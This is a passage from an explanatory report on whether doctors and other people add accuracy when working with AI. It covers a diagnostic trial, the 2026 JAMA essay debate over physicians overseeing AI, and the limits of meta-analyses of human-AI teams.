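One trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, is more informative here than the pooled results. It randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working on diagnostic cases. In two groups, the clinician and a language model assessed each case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were 85% accurate if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with ordinary resources and 90% for the model alone. The differences between the model and the clinicians using it were not statistically significant, but the trial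 clearly found augmentation and no sign of synergy.

### The dispute over doctors who oversee AI

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla that drew a practical conclusion from this kind of result. As quoted in *Medical Economics*, they argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two working together, so doctors who try to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the four expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks on its own by 2030.

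"Worse" here means worse than the AI alone. The doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* fit the argument because they scored below the model, but they also scored well above doctors who worked without it. A patient who can see only a doctor is better off if that doctor uses the model.

Emanuel's explanation, in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), is that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time will mostly introduce errors. The arithmetic from the theory section supports him if accuracy is all that counts. A doctor who catches half of such an AI's errors still makes the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own if she wrongly overrides more than about one in 2,000 of its right answers, and few people make mistakes that rarely.

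For a 90% accurate model like the one in the trial, the limit would be about one right answer in 18. The severity of errors matters as well as accuracy, because missing a fatal drug interaction does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

The prediction that doctors will do more damage as AI improves also assumes that they won't learn to defer to it. The pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' data comes from comparing different experiments, not from giving the same people a steadily improving AI. Doctors who see that an AI is nearly always right may override it less, and a doctor who never overrides it does no damage. But she is then useless as a safeguard, which is a better reason to remove her than the predicted damage.

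John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some contradict its conclusions, according to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a report by *Wired*. His example was a study in which most patients had trouble getting the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. He also told Axios that there is more to practicing medicine than performing a diagnostic test.

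The objection to simulations is fair, but it also weakens the AMA's position, because much of the evidence that AI helps doctors comes from simulations. The chatbot study raises a more serious problem for the essay. In most experiments, the "AI alone" receives a case that someone has already prepared. If a doctor has to question the patient before the AI can answer accurately, the AI can't achieve its solo score without her, and beating that score is the wrong test of whether she is useful.

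Robert Wachter, a physician who had criticised the essay, makes this point in a debate with two of its authors. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when it has curated facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way, but he thinks the essay neglects what else doctors do for patients. He also expects AI to learn eventually to work from messy cases, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about when that will happen.

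Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the chatbot study used volunteers to relay somebody else's symptoms. One volunteer described the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache", a mistake the patient would probably not have made. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned the patients itself and recommended treatment. The doctors then saw the patients and could consult the AI's recommendations, but their own were worse.

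That is better evidence than written cases, but Emanuel and Baker-Butler don't say whether the doctors read the AI's advice. If the doctors never opened it, the result would show only that the AI was better than unaided doctors, not what happens when doctors oversee it.

The argument has since become more about professional standing. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the AMA and five specialty societies said that describing AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. This was a day after the US health secretary praised second opinions from AI. A second opinion is a decision aid, and the evidence for aids of that kind is much stronger than the evidence for treatment without a doctor.

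### What the experiments leave out

A meta-analysis is limited by the experiments it combines, and many of those involve tasks unlike real work. Participants judge one case after another with nothing else to do, and their mistakes harm nobody. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies from 2015 to 2025, found that most studies reported benefits, but that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom what happened to patients. Longer follow-up can change the conclusion. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, found many more cancers at screening, but two years of follow-up showed no clear reduction in the cancers that turned up later.

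Vaccaro and colleagues add that the studies they analyzed may have used unrepresentative tasks. Their inclusion rules also left out any task that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, so the meta-analysis misses the cases where the combination would be most valuable.

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline pointed out in 2025 that some experiments also don't tell participants what they need to know to choose well. As Berger and colleagues summarise the criticism, even an ideally rational participant could not have identified the right response in some of these studies, so those studies' conclusions about human bias are unwarranted.

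In a hypothetical study, a participant is 70% sure that a review is genuine, and the AI, whose evidence is independent of hers, calls it fake. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the chance that the review is genuine is still 61%, and she should keep her answer. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the chance is only 21%, and she should switch. An experimenter who doesn't tell her the AI's accuracy, or let her discover it, can't fairly call it under-reliance when she keeps her answer.

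This criticism affects how we should interpret the −0.23 more than it affects its size. Participants working with the AI did score worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. But part of the loss may be due to missing information about the AI's accuracy rather than poor judgement, and a designer can supply information more easily than she can improve judgement. Many real users lack the same information, because nobody has measured how accurate the AI is on their own cases.

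The effect of an aid can also change as people use it. A single session of thirty cases shows how beginners behave, and only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of AI changed over the session. The evidence from longer use is mixed. Bailey's participants became worse at monitoring with experience, while fact-checkers needed the AI's evidence less as they gained practice.

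Long use can change the baseline. Suppose a doctor is 75% accurate alone and 80% accurate with an aid. After a year she is still 80% accurate with it, but her unaided accuracy has fallen to 70%. The measured benefit of the aid has doubled from 5 points to 10, but only because she has become less accurate without it. Researchers therefore have to specify whether they are comparing her aided accuracy with her current unaided accuracy or with the accuracy she would have had if she had never used the aid. This choice doesn't arise in most short experiments, and pooling them in a meta-analysis can't resolve it.

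The averages also leave out how many of the AI's errors people caught.

### What stronger AI may change

The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues mostly used traditional AI, such as image classifiers, rather than systems that generate text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall loss or gain compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone. That result gave some reason to hope that the losses were disappearing.

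*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated successor that extends the analysis to newer systems, suggests otherwise. It found that people with AI still did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53 over 1,955 effect sizes. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an average of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, allowed this second comparison, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything to the AI.

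The loss is larger than the 2024 figure of −0.23, though chance could explain the difference. It could also have grown without any change in how people use advice. If the average loss stays at 0.54 where AI is stronger and the average gain stays at 0.46 where people are stronger, an overall figure of −0.23 means that people were stronger in about 31% of the results, and −0.35 means that they were stronger in about 19%. This rough calculation shows how the average could keep falling simply because AI becomes stronger than people in more tasks.

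People with AI help should continue to do better than unaided people, because following a better AI is enough to produce that gain. When the AI is stronger than the person, the two together do worse than the AI alone. That result has already held through one change of technology, and it will probably continue wherever people make the final decision and trust their own answers too much, though the loss may shrink as people learn to defer. Where people are stronger than the AI, the two together should still do better than either alone, but in fewer and fewer tasks.

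The finding that explanations and confidence scores make no difference is much less secure, because many of the explanations in those experiments were highlighted words or lists of weights. A language model can quote its sources or set out a calculation line by line, which may be far easier to check, but it can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The apparent gain in creating content is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant even in 2024, and Vaccaro and colleagues attributed it to people supplying the inspiration while the AI filled in the routine parts. A more inventive AI might not need people to supply the inspiration.

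Stronger AI will also make catch rates harder to measure. With the usual 30 cases per participant, an AI that is right 90% of the time gives each participant about three errors to catch, while one that is right 99% of the time gives most participants none. Researchers can plant errors, as in the NHS mammogram experiment, but then participants see mistakes far more often than they would at work and may become more watchful than they would be there.
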